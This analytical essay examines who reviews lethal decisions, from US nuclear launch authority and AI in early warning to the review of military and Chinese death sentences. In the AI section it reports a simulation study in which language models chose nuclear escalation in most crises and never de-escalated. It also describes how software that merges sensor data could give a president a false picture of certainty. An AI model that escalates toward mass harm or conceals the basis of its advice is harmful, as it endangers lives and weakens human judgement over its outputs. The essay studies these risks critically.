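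The crews would also have little basis for objecting. They sit underground and don't know why the President gave the order or whether enemy missiles are on the way. Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers presume that an order from the proper authority is legal. Only the senior officers at the command centre and Strategic Command would know enough to challenge a launch order.

### How far can an officer refuse?

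In 1973 Air Force Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to join a missile crew when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge. According to the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, the Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer, and Hering replied that he needed to know it as a human being.

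The Air Force had a practical case, since a crew with two minutes to act can't assess the President's state of mind, and a deterrent is less convincing if every crew has to try. But Hering's question also applied to the people above him, none of whom had the job of checking the President's sanity before a launch.

General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, gave the best-known official answer at a security forum in Halifax, Canada, in November 2017. He said he would tell the President if an order was illegal. He expected that the President would then ask what would be legal, and that the two of them would work out other options. The Congressional Research Service likewise thinks that legal doubts are more likely to change an order than to produce a refusal.

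It is less clear what would happen if the President insisted. A senator asked Kehler that at the hearing where Feaver testified, and Kehler said he didn't know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the same hearing that the President could replace a commander or defense secretary who resisted. An officer who refuses an order that turns out to have been lawful can face five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime.

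Hyten's answer covers only illegal orders, and the law permits a lot. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans. Military lawyers review the prepared options in advance, so an officer would find it hard to call one unlawful on its face. But their review can't settle whether the circumstances justify using that option. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) thought an unjustified order could definitely succeed if the President chose a prepared option against Russia, China or North Korea.

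Senior officials have twice tried to add a check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to come to him or Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Around the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers to call him if Trump ordered one. But Milley told Congress that the chairman is in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Officers would have had no duty to obey either man's instruction, and a President who knew about it could have bypassed him. Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, a 2026 legal commentary, seriously doubts that the duty to refuse illegal orders would now restrain a president, which leaves plain insubordination as the remaining check.

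### Arkhipov and Petrov

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew were short of air and out of touch with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped calm him, and B-59 surfaced.

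There is only thin evidence that the officers voted on whether to fire the torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone voted no, which would have made his consent a true confirmation requirement. Orlov, however, said that the captain, Savitsky, calmed down after talking to his colleagues. Other veterans of the flotilla doubted that Savitsky came close to firing, and Soviet officers disagreed about whose consent was needed to fire the torpedo. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew over and fired near it.

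On 26 September 1983, the computers at Petrov's warning centre near Moscow reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would surely involve more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system, so he told his superiors that the alarm was false. Ground radars didn't confirm the attack. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected from clouds.

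People disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. He couldn't launch anything himself. Russia's mission to the UN stated in 2006 that neither superpower would have decided to launch based on a single source, so the radars should have exposed the mistake. That is probably right, though it comes from a government defending its own system. A false report would still have used up some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to decide, in a year when they feared an American first strike.

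Arkhipov argued with a captain who couldn't reach Moscow, and Petrov rejected a machine's warning before any leader had to respond to it, so neither man refused an order from a head of state. Petrov's judgement was useful because he knew something about American strategy that the software didn't account for. We remember both cases because they ended well, so they can't show how often officers in such positions make the right decision.

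### Should someone else certify a first strike?

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposed a formal check on orders for the United States to use nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the President, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could delegate the task. The rule wouldn't apply if the country were under enemy attack.

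Betts and Waxman worried about both a rash president and officers who might refuse a justified order because they doubted it. Certification would reassure those officers, so it could secure the President's power as well as limit it. It would also give them firm legal grounds to refuse an uncertified order, and make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to insert a false order.

Critics fear delay, and the exemption for enemy attack answers them well when missiles are already in the air. It answers them less well when the President wants to strike first, believing that an enemy is about to launch. Knight-Boyle asks how officials would decide whether the exemption applied, and settling that could take up the time available. An official might also be dead or out of reach. Responsible Statecraft (2021) answers that the government could use an existing emergency system to track the officials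 and quickly get their assent or veto.

The effect on deterrence is harder to assess. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, partly because it wants to deter attacks on its allies. An enemy might take the threat less seriously if the defense secretary and attorney general also had to approve the order. But the enemy would be betting that, in a grave crisis, one of them would defy the President who chose them. They are weak safeguards for the same reason, since they are unlikely to defy that President. The attorney general would also certify only that the order was legal, so a lawful but disastrous order would still pass that review.

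A rival plan would require the vice president and the speaker of the House to agree to a launch. They are next in line for the presidency, and the President can't dismiss them. But the plan would give a congressional leader a share in a military decision, and Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) notes that the constitutional line between Congress and the President is not always clear. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends a milder reform, in which more departments would review the prepared options in advance. That would improve the options without giving anyone a veto when the President orders a launch.

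Members of Congress introduced bills in 2025 to require either congressional approval or the defense secretary's certification for a first strike. Knight-Boyle doubts that such bills can pass and concludes that the President's sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist. That seems too pessimistic about first use, where there is the least reason to hurry. The question may become more pressing. According to Mail.ru's *Пентагон пересматривает ядерную доктрину США*, a Russian news report from August 2026, the Pentagon is redrafting its nuclear guidance to give the President more options he could realistically use.

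### What governments have promised about AI

The promises to keep humans in control cover different parts of the process, and the widest is in the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review. It committed the government to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning and advice. Britain and France joined the United States in a similarly worded commitment that year. But a posture review is an administration's policy, so the next administration can drop it without asking Congress.

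In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such joint statement by the United States and China, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether either country has taken steps in line with the statement.

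Congress addressed the matter the following month in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the text, under which AI should not compromise the way weapons work, the checks on messages from commanders, or the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section therefore protects the steps after the President has decided. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives its official title, which includes "sense of Congress", the usual label for a view that creates no enforceable duty. Encode, a group that helped to develop the section, states in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

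Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said after their meeting in Shenzhen that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions. "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

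The two leaders also issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. The three repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Greek outlet Newsbomb, which printed the full text, noted that the declaration doesn't mention AI. So Russia, which inherited a partly automated retaliation system from the Soviet Union, made no promise in the declaration about human control.

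### AI in warning and advice

A president could make the final decision alone, as all these promises require, while relying on software for all his information. Early-warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects AI to change how they process, verify and present information. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), think nuclear uses of AI are not a priority for the Pentagon now, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of command systems.

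The present system compares data from infrared satellites and ground radars because sensors that work on different physical principles are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose that the chance of a real attack in a given hour is 1 in 100,000, that each kind of sensor always detects an attack, and that each gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 hours. After one alarm, the probability of an attack is only about 1 per cent, because false alarms are a hundred times as common as attacks. If both sensors raise the alarm independently, the probability rises to about 91 per cent. But if one program interprets both sets of signals and misreads them in the same way, the second alarm adds no information, and the probability is still about 1 per cent, though the president may think it is 91 per cent.

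Software may also be used to predict a launch. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing use of AI in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile while it is still on the ground, and argues that assurances about a human in the loop miss this danger. Under the Betts and Waxman proposal, the President would no longer need officials' certificates if they treated such a prediction as an enemy attack, so a false prediction could remove that check when it was needed.

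A chatbot that advised the President would raise other problems. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports a King's College London study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played out nuclear crises. According to the article, the 95 per cent is the share of games with "nuclear signalling", which is less than a strike. But Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, and GPT-5.2 used them in 79 per cent. No model chose to surrender or de-escalate. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is a bad sign for advice that a president would need within ten minutes. The models were playing characters in a game with no human adviser to contradict them, and newer models may behave differently.

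The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its systems for failures that AI could introduce. Reviewers could check whether officers can still do what Petrov did when he compared the satellite warning with the radars, which had detected nothing, and with his own idea of what an attack would look like. A program that displayed each sensor's data separately would keep that possible, while one that merged everything into a single confidence score would make it much harder, even though both would keep a human in the loop.

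## What has the review of death sentences achieved in military justice?

Reviewers have saved many people whom military courts condemned to death, but they have been much worse at noticing that a trial was unfair. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln approved only 39 of 303 death sentences against Dakota men. British commanders confirmed about one in nine death sentences in the First World War and its aftermath. But after Black soldiers were tried over a riot in Houston in 1917, officials in Washington judged all three trials sound, and in 2023 the army set aside every conviction. Most of these reviewers had days or months to decide, unlike a president facing a missile warning, so lack of time can't explain all their mistakes.

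### What reaches the reviewer

A court-martial is a military trial, usually before a panel of officers. Traditionally, a commander orders the trial and picks the panel. The panel hears the witnesses, decides on guilt and passes sentence. A clerk or officer records the charges, the testimony and the sentence, and lawyers may check this record for errors. The record then goes to an officer or official called the confirming authority. Under this confirmation rule, no one may carry out a death sentence until the confirming authority approves it.

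The confirming authority rarely meets the prisoner or hears a witness. An authority in the capital is further from local anger and can compare hundreds of cases that separate courts saw one at a time. But he depends on what people in the courtroom said and wrote down, so if nobody asked a witness how he recognised a man in the dark, the record won't contain the answer.

Review did not always protect the accused. Before 1920, an American commander could send an acquittal, or a sentence he thought too lenient, back to the court for reconsideration, according to *Military Justice in Turmoil*, a lecture by the army historian Borch (2017).

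### Lincoln and the Dakota trials

War broke out in Minnesota in August 1862, after the US government was late with treaty payments to the Dakota and traders refused them food on credit. The army won within weeks and put its prisoners before a commission of five officers. Between 28 September and 3 November, the commission tried nearly 400 men and condemned 303 (Chomsky 1990, *The United States-Dakota War Trials*). It heard nearly forty cases on its last day. It thought taking part in a battle deserved death, so it could convict a prisoner in a few minutes if he admitted firing shots (UMKC School of Law, *The Dakota Conflict Trials*).

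The sentences needed Lincoln's signature. The general in Minnesota telegraphed only a list of names, and Lincoln immediately asked for the full records. He described his review in the U.S. Senate's *Message of the President of the United States*, printed that December. He first looked for men guilty of rape, expecting to find many, and found two. He then looked for others who had taken part in massacres of settlers and not just in battles, which brought the total to 40. The commission had recommended ten years' imprisonment for one of these men, who had testified against others, so Lincoln ordered the execution of the other 39.

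Two lawyers, George Whiting and Francis Ruggles, did most of the reading. The records reached Washington two or three days before Congress met on 1 December, and Lincoln signed the order on 6 December, so the two men had little more than a week to review over 300 cases. Lincoln also skipped the usual legal review by the army's chief lawyer. According to Friends of the Lincoln Collection's *Lincoln & The 1862 Minnesota Sioux Trials*, Whiting and Ruggles had to decide only who deserved mercy, not whether the trials were lawful.

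Their instructions still corrected the commission's worst error. The Union held captured Confederates as prisoners of war and did not hang them for killing soldiers in battle. Lincoln applied much the same principle to the Dakota, despite heavy pressure. A senator and two congressmen from Minnesota warned him that if he stopped the executions, the public would "dispose of these wretches without law".

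But the new test relied on the trials for its facts, so it could be no more reliable than they were. The summaries that Lincoln sent to the Senate include men convicted because a witness reported hearing them boast of a killing. At least two of the 39 entries mainly describe fighting. One man had urged the Dakota forward in battle and opposed giving up captives, and another had kept an army captain talking while the Dakota surrounded his company. A reviewer could call the second case treachery, but neither entry describes a massacre of settlers. Chomsky argues that the commission should have tried the men only for breaking the customary rules of war, that few convictions would meet that standard, and that the flaws in the trials make even Lincoln's decisions questionable.

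A reviewer's decision to spare someone works only if the people carrying it out know whom it covers. Lincoln reprieved one more man at the last minute, and the army hanged 38 at Mankato on 26 December. Because several prisoners had similar names, Lincoln's order also gave each man's trial number, and University of Illinois Springfield notes that he warned the authorities about one possible confusion. Historians generally believe that the army still hanged a prisoner known as Chaska, who was not on the list and had protected a captive woman and her children, in place of someone with a similar name.

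### 3,080 sentences in the British army

The War Office's *Statistics of the Military Effort of the British Empire* (1922) counts 3,080 death sentences between August 1914 and March 1920, of which the army carried out 346, or 11 per cent. Desertion accounted for 266 of the executions, murder for 37 and cowardice for 18.

On the Western Front, the record of a capital case went up through the condemned man's battalion, brigade, division, corps and army. Each commander added an opinion. These opinions covered how the man had behaved in action, whether he had deserted deliberately, how good discipline was in his unit, and whether the army needed to make an example of someone. Army lawyers checked whether the conviction was legal, and the commander-in-chief, Sir John French until December 1915 and then Douglas Haig, made the final decision.

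The last two considerations had nothing to do with what the man had done. In the approval threshold given earlier, bad discipline in a battalion raised B, the supposed benefit of an execution, without changing p, the probability that he was guilty. If two men did the same thing, the one in the battalion with worse discipline was more likely to be shot. Some reasons for mercy also had little to do with guilt. The army was short of men, and an Act of 1915 let commanders suspend a prison sentence and send the soldier back to the trenches.

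Private Harry Farr's case shows how little evidence could reach Haig, who made the final decision. Farr spent about five months in hospital with shell shock in 1915. In September 1916 he refused to go up to the front line, and a court tried him for cowardice. Nobody represented him, and the doctor who had treated him had been wounded and couldn't testify. The court had a short certificate from another doctor saying Farr's condition was satisfactory. Haig confirmed the sentence without evidence from the doctor who knew most about the illness, and a firing squad shot Farr two weeks after the trial.

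The commutation rate of nearly 90 per cent probably overstates how many of the courts' mistakes the reviewers corrected, because the courts knew that most death sentences would not stand. An officer who thought a deserter deserved prison could vote for death, recommend mercy and leave the decision to Haig. Some of the 2,734 commutations probably reversed sentences that the court never expected anyone to carry out. The rate also doesn't show whether the reviewers upheld the right 346 sentences. In 2006 Parliament pardoned 306 of the executed men, including Farr, as victims of the war, though the Act left their convictions and sentences in place.

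### Houston, 1917

In the summer of 1917, the US Army sent a battalion of the 24th Infantry, a regiment of Black soldiers, to guard a building site outside Houston. City policemen abused the soldiers from the start. On 23 August two policemen beat and arrested a private. When Corporal Charles Baltimore, a military policeman, asked the two men what had happened, one of them shot at him, beat him and arrested him. A rumour that Baltimore was dead reached the camp, and that evening somebody shouted that a white mob was coming. More than 100 soldiers took rifles and marched into the city. Nineteen people died in the violence, four of them soldiers.

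The army tried 118 men in three groups. The following figures, except those for executions, come from the letter that Secretary of War Newton Baker sent President Woodrow Wilson a year after the riot (Baker (1918), in *Newton D. Baker to Woodrow Wilson*). Some of the executions took place after he wrote.

| Trial | Tried | Convicted | Sentenced to death | Executed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
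| Nesbit, November 1917 | 63 | 58 | 13 | 13 |
| Washington, December 1917 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Tillman, ended March 1918 | 40 | 37 | 11 | 1 |
| All three | 118 | 110 | 29 | 19 |

One officer, Major Harry Grier, defended all 63 men in the first trial. According to HistoryNet, he had taught law but was not a qualified lawyer, and he had two weeks to prepare against a team of experienced prosecutors. Major General John Ruckman, the regional commander, had convened the court and in wartime could also confirm its sentences. He kept the verdicts secret, confirmed the thirteen death sentences and had the men hanged at sunrise on 11 December. Accounts differ on whether the men had twelve hours' notice or two days'. They had no chance to ask for mercy, and nobody in Washington had seen the trial record before they were hanged.

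Ruckman acted within the law, because the Articles of War, the army's legal code, did not require him to send death sentences to the President in wartime. But they let him suspend a sentence until the President had considered it, and HistoryNet rightly finds his decision not to do so hard to defend. The prisoners were in custody in Texas, and a few months' delay would have done the army very little harm.

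After a public outcry, Baker ordered that no death sentence passed inside the United States be carried out until officials in Washington had reviewed the record and the President had acted. The order did not cover the war zone in France. It came in time for the sixteen men condemned in the second and third trials.

Several army lawyers, the army's chief lawyer and Baker reviewed those records and all reached the same conclusion. Baker told Wilson that there were no serious legal flaws, that the courts had protected all the rights of the accused, and that the evidence against them was overwhelming. He said much the same about the first trial.

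Baker nevertheless recommended mercy for ten of the sixteen. He proposed to hang only those whom the evidence showed to have killed a particular person. These were five men who had shot a passing motorist and Private William Boone, who had killed a wounded man who was on his hands and knees. The other ten had joined the riot, but nobody had proved that they had killed anyone themselves. Baker asked Wilson to state publicly that commuting their sentences implied no doubt about the trials and that he was rewarding the loyalty of Black Americans in the war. Wilson commuted all ten sentences.

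The army then overlooked Boone when it hanged the other five on 17 September 1918, and he believed he was one of the men Wilson had spared. Three days later the War Department telegraphed to ask why he was still alive, and the army hanged him on 24 September.

### Why every reader agreed

Baker stressed that his lawyers had examined the records independently. They may have worked separately, but they read the same transcripts and belonged to the department that had run the trials. A fifth reader was no more likely than the first to find a fault that the transcript didn't show.

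A single defence officer could cause that kind of fault. Suppose one soldier could clear himself by testifying that the man beside him had fired. A lawyer who represents both men can't draw out that testimony without harming the second, so he may not ask for it. The transcript then contains no wrong ruling and no sign of the missing testimony. In WVTF's *Historian fights to clear the names of black soldiers who rioted* (2017), Borch says that even the best trial lawyer couldn't represent 63 men with different levels of guilt. Baker wrote that "able counsel" had defended them in each case.

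The reviewers' outlook also mattered. Baker thought the accused had agreed among themselves not to testify and to hide facts from the courts. A reviewer who trusted the courts less might have asked whether frightened men with one overworked defender had other reasons to keep quiet. In *The largest murder trial in the history of the United States* (Moore, 2026), a California appeal judge writes that prosecutors threatened prisoners with hanging to get statements, and that they relied on faulty roll calls, taken in the chaos after the riot, to prove who had left the camp. A reviewer who assumed that the officers were honest and careful would have had little reason to question either kind of evidence.

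Moore also writes that no witness identified any soldier as personally committing a murder. That is hard to reconcile with Baker's account of Boone and the five who shot the motorist. But if it is true of the first trial, Baker's test would have spared all thirteen men Ruckman hanged. Baker never applied the test to them in his letter, and he had an obvious reason not to. He could still commute the later sentences, but doubting the first trial would have meant admitting that the army might have hanged men who should have lived.

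In 2020 and 2021 the South Texas College of Law petitioned the army to re-examine the cases, and retired generals asked for clemency. An army board then reviewed each conviction and unanimously recommended setting aside all 110. In the U.S. Army's *Army sets aside convictions of 110 Black Soldiers* (2023), the secretary of the army accepts that the men were "wrongly treated because of their race" and did not get fair trials. So an army body could recognize the problem once people outside the army had prompted it to look and none of its members had a part in the trials to defend.

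This does not establish that all 110 were innocent, since someone killed the motorist. Baker told Wilson that justice had been done, which goes beyond saying that the trials were legal. That weakens the defense that he asked whether the trials met the law of 1917, which allowed one officer to defend 63 men, while the later board asked whether they were fair.

### From boards of review to the President

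Brigadier General Samuel Ansell, the army's acting chief lawyer, was furious when he learned of the December hangings. He argued that he could overturn a conviction under an old statute that gave his office the power to "revise" the records of courts-martial. Enoch Crowder, who formally held the post but was busy running the draft, replied that the army's lawyers could only advise. Their dispute came from different views of what a court-martial was for. Crowder saw it as a commander's tool for keeping discipline, and his side argued that a general trusted with 15,000 men in battle should also be trusted with their punishment. Ansell thought that soldiers should have some of the protections of a civilian trial.

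Crowder won at first. General Order No. 7, issued on 17 January 1918, suspended the death sentences it covered until the army's lawyers had reviewed their legality. The department set up boards of review, but commanders could still ignore the boards' opinions. Ansell campaigned for a court of three civilian judges with lifetime tenure, lost his general's rank and resigned. In 1920 Congress wrote the boards into law and required at least three officers on each, so army officers still reviewed the army's trials.

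*Why Did Congress Amend the Articles of War after World War II?* (Borch, 2024) describes a later case that shows the weakness of that arrangement, though the penalty was dismissal rather than death. In 1943 Lieutenant Sidney Shapiro was defending a soldier accused of assault. He put another man in the defendant's place, and the victim and other witnesses identified the impostor as the attacker. The army charged Shapiro with delaying the trial. He received the charges at 12:40 p.m. for a trial at 2:00, at least 35 miles away, and by 5:30 the court had convicted and sentenced him. A board of review upheld the result, the army's chief lawyer agreed, and President Franklin Roosevelt confirmed it. A civilian court established how the trial had come about only after Shapiro sued for his back pay. In 1947 it declared the conviction void and called the affair a flagrant case of "military despotism".

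There is also evidence that review made the courts harsher. After the war a clemency board reduced 27,500 sentences, 85 per cent of those it examined. A committee of civilian lawyers heard that one general had let the members of his court know that he expected the maximum sentence every time. He had no power to increase a sentence, so he wanted one that he could cut to whatever he thought right. A man convicted by that court depended on the general to reduce his sentence, because the members who had heard the evidence no longer used their own judgement about the punishment.

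In 1948 Congress placed a council of three generals above the army's boards, with the power to weigh evidence and judge whether witnesses were credible. In 1950 Congress replaced the Articles of War with the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which applies to all the armed forces. Edmund Morgan, who had worked for Ansell in the First World War, led the drafting. The code created the civilian appeal court that Ansell had wanted, but without lifetime tenure for its judges.

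Under the present code, all twelve members of a panel must agree on a death sentence. A military appeal court, the successor to the boards of review, must then examine the case, followed by the civilian judges of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. The prisoner can then ask the Supreme Court to hear it. Under Article 57, the execution cannot take place until the President approves it, and he can commute the sentence. This arrangement is much stronger than the one in 1918, when Wilson had the transcripts and the opinion of the department that had produced them.

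The review is also very slow. The army hanged Private John Bennett in April 1961, more than six years after his trial, and the military executed nobody else for the rest of the century. In 2008, President George W. Bush approved the execution of Ronald Gray, a soldier convicted of several murders and rapes. A federal court halted the execution, and litigation prevented it for more than fifteen years afterwards.

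### General Franklin overturns a verdict

Until 2013, local commanders kept most of their old power over lesser sentences, including the power to throw out a guilty verdict for any reason. In November 2012 a panel of officers at Aviano Air Base in Italy convicted Lieutenant Colonel James Wilkerson, a fighter pilot, of sexually assaulting a guest at his home. The panel sentenced him to a year in prison and dismissal from the Air Force. In February 2013 Lieutenant General Craig Franklin, the commander responsible for the case, set the conviction aside and restored Wilkerson to duty.

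Franklin had not attended the trial, and his legal adviser had recommended that he uphold the verdict. He wrote to the secretary of the Air Force that he had studied the record and the letters supporting Wilkerson, and that he had a reasonable doubt. He found the account given by Wilkerson and his wife more believable than the accuser's. He also thought such an act would be out of character for a devoted father and successful officer.

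The panel had watched all three people answer questions, while Franklin relied on documents and on his idea of what a good officer is like. His trust in officers helped the accused, whereas Baker's similar trust had counted against the accused. A reviewer who reads that a witness contradicted herself may well have noticed something the panel missed. Franklin's defenders replied that Congress had given commanders this power so that they could act on such doubts, and that a commander who signs a verdict he doesn't believe is not reviewing it.

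Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel asked Congress to limit the power, although he acknowledged that commanders rarely used it to overturn serious convictions. Congress did so in December 2013. Commanders could no longer set aside a guilty verdict except for certain minor offences, and they could not normally cancel a dismissal or a prison sentence of more than six months. They also had to give written reasons for any change they made. The drawback is that a soldier whose commander sees a real flaw in a serious conviction has to wait for the appeal courts to correct it.

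Congress rewrote the rules again in 2016 and listed death among the sentences that a commander generally may not reduce, commute or suspend. An officer in Ruckman's position today generally could not spare the prisoner, and he could not carry out a death sentence on his own authority.

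## What has the review of death sentences achieved in civilian criminal justice?

Civilian reviewers have stopped a large share of death sentences, though often for reasons other than doubt about guilt. China's Supreme People's Court refused to approve about 15 per cent of the death sentences it reviewed in 2007. British home secretaries reprieved almost half of the people condemned between 1900 and 1949, mostly because hanging seemed too harsh. American courts have reversed about half of the death sentences passed since the early 1970s, usually because of a legal error. Yet each system executed people whose convictions were later discredited.

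| Review | Who decides | What they examine | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China since 2007 | Judges of the Supreme People's Court | The case file and the prisoner's answers to their questions | Approve the sentence, or cancel it and usually order a retrial |
| Britain until the 1960s | The Home Secretary, on officials' advice | Trial papers, police and medical reports, petitions | Advise the monarch to spare the prisoner |
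| American appeal | Usually the state's highest court | The trial record | Overturn the conviction or the sentence |
| American clemency | A governor, a board or the President | Anything they choose | Reduce the sentence or pardon the prisoner |

Chinese review and American appeal follow a confirmation rule, under which nobody may carry out a death sentence until judges approve it. Mercy works more like a veto, because the execution normally goes ahead unless a home secretary or governor intervenes.

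### China delegates the power

China has long sent death sentences to the capital for review. Under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), a capital case went from the county magistrate up through the province to Beijing, where judicial officials examined it and the emperor made the final decision. Many condemned prisoners then waited for the autumn assizes, a yearly review in which officials decided whom to execute, whom to hold for another year and whom to show mercy.

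In January 1980, China's new criminal laws required the Supreme People's Court (SPC) to review every death sentence. The rule lasted only a few months because crime had risen after Mao's death and the court lacked the resources to review all the death sentences that followed, according to Minas (2009), in *Kill Fewer, Kill Carefully*. The legislature's standing committee let the SPC delegate approval of death sentences for murder, rape, robbery, arson and other serious crimes to provincial high courts for the rest of the year. In 1981 the committee extended the arrangement to the end of 1983, this time to suppress active criminals "promptly". In August 1983 the government began its first "strike hard" campaign against crime, which led to an estimated 5,000 executions in three months, and the delegation became indefinite.

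The government was now delegating to speed up executions rather than to cope with a shortage of reviewers, so it had little reason to solve the shortage by hiring more. Gao Mingxuan, a Chinese law professor, later remarked that nobody had expected a measure meant for one year to last more than twenty.

In 1981 the SPC kept the power to review death sentences for counter-revolutionary crimes and corruption. These cases mattered most to the party, but they weren't obviously the ones where a court was most likely to convict the wrong person. By about 2005, provincial courts were reviewing over 90 per cent of death sentences, according to a Chinese report cited in *SPC Takes Additional Steps to Reclaim Authority Over Death Penalty Review* by the CECC, a US government commission that monitors China. The provincial high courts also heard the appeals in these cases, so the same court conducted both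 the appeal and the review. The CECC's *SPC to Commission Research on the Death Penalty Review System* reports a concern that this could lead to errors.

### Nie Shubin and Hugjiltu

Two executions from this period became notorious. In April 1995 the authorities in Hebei province executed Nie Shubin, aged 20, for the rape and murder of a woman. In June 1996 the authorities in Inner Mongolia executed Hugjiltu, aged 18, about two months after the death of a woman whose body he had reported finding in a public toilet. In both cases the provincial high court rejected the appeal and also approved the execution.

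In 2005 two other men, both in custody, confessed to the killings. Inner Mongolia's high court acquitted Hugjiltu in 2014, and the SPC acquitted Nie in 2016 because the evidence was insufficient. The SPC did not find that the man who had confessed to that killing was guilty. The Death Penalty Information Center's *What to Know* page on innocence oversimplifies Nie's case when it says China cleared both men once the real killers had been identified.

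A careful reading of the files could have given the provincial judges reason to refuse approval in both cases. The records of Nie's first five days of questioning were missing, and Hugjiltu's account of the killing didn't match the autopsy. In the Houston courts-martial, by contrast, reviewers couldn't tell from the transcripts what an overworked defender had failed to ask. But the provincial judges were working under a policy that favoured speed, and they were reviewing convictions that their own court had just upheld. Judges in Beijing might still have faced pressure for speed, but they wouldn't have been reviewing their own court's decisions.

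The confessions strengthened the case for central review, but they can't fully explain its return, because officials and scholars had been proposing it since the late 1990s. The law had even required it again from 1997, but an SPC order kept most reviews in the provinces. Minas argues that the government took the power back because more reliable courts would serve economic growth and the party's legitimacy. He doesn't think it was preparing to abolish the death penalty or giving in to foreign critics. He warns that the government could loosen the rules again if its priorities changed.

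### What Beijing reviews, and how often it refuses

The court resumed its review of all death sentences on 1 January 2007. It added three criminal tribunals to its existing two and recruited judges from lower courts and law schools. Its rules require the judges to check the facts, the law, the procedure and whether death is an appropriate sentence. If the facts are unclear or the evidence is insufficient, they must refuse approval and send the case back.

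Three judges read the file and can visit the scene of the crime. Under the 2007 rules, they were to question the prisoner "in principle", and a 2012 revision of the Criminal Procedure Law made this compulsory. The case then goes to a deputy president of the court and then to an internal committee for the final decision, according to an unnamed court official in Caixin Global's *Problems Remain in China's Death Penalty System Even After Reforms* (2017). The public doesn't know how many judges sit on the committee or how it works. If the court approves the sentence, a lower court must carry it out within seven days.

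A refusal rarely ends the case. The court said in 2007 that it would normally order a retrial and would change a sentence itself only in certain cases with several death sentences or several defendants. Amnesty International objected that the number of retrials seemed unlimited, so a prisoner could face the same charge repeatedly.

The number of executions in China is a state secret, so outsiders rely on percentages that officials choose to release. A senior judge said the high court had overturned 15 per cent of death sentences in 2007 (JURIST, *China high court overturned 15 percent of death sentences in 2007*, 2008). The rate for the first half of 2008 was about the same, according to Dui Hua (2008), a human rights group that follows Chinese prisoners. Dui Hua also noted an estimate that courts had passed roughly 30 per cent fewer death sentences in 2007 than in 2006.

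If these figures are right, most of the reduction happened before any file reached Beijing. Suppose the lower courts passed 100 death sentences in 2006 and the provincial reviewers approved them all. A 30 per cent fall leaves 70 in 2007, and refusing 15 per cent of those leaves about 60. Lower courts passing fewer death sentences would account for 30 of the 40 executions avoided. Susan Trevaskes reports in *Forum* that the court claimed executions fell by a third. That is a little less than 40 per cent, as one would expect if provincial reviewers were already refusing some cases in 2006.

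Lower courts had a reason to be careful. A court spokesman called a returned case "a matter of shame for the lower court" in a *China Daily* article that appears in Hands Off Cain's *China. Fewer Executions After Legal Reform*. Officers on a British army court-martial could vote for death and leave mercy to Haig, but a Chinese judge who does the same now risks embarrassment. A court might also try to avoid shame by making a weak case file look stronger before sending it for review, and outsiders cannot check whether this happens.

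It is hard to tell how much of this came from correcting errors. Jiang Xingchang, a vice-president of the SPC, said that provincial courts would have authorised executions that his court refused (Death Penalty Information Center's *China Reports Fewest Death Sentences in a Decade*). He didn't say how many of those prisoners might be innocent and how many were guilty but deserved a lighter sentence. Lower courts also used the suspended death sentence more often, which normally becomes a prison term if the prisoner commits no serious crime for two years. In 2007, courts passed more suspended death sentences than immediate ones for the first time, which looks more like leniency than a discovery that police had arrested the wrong people.

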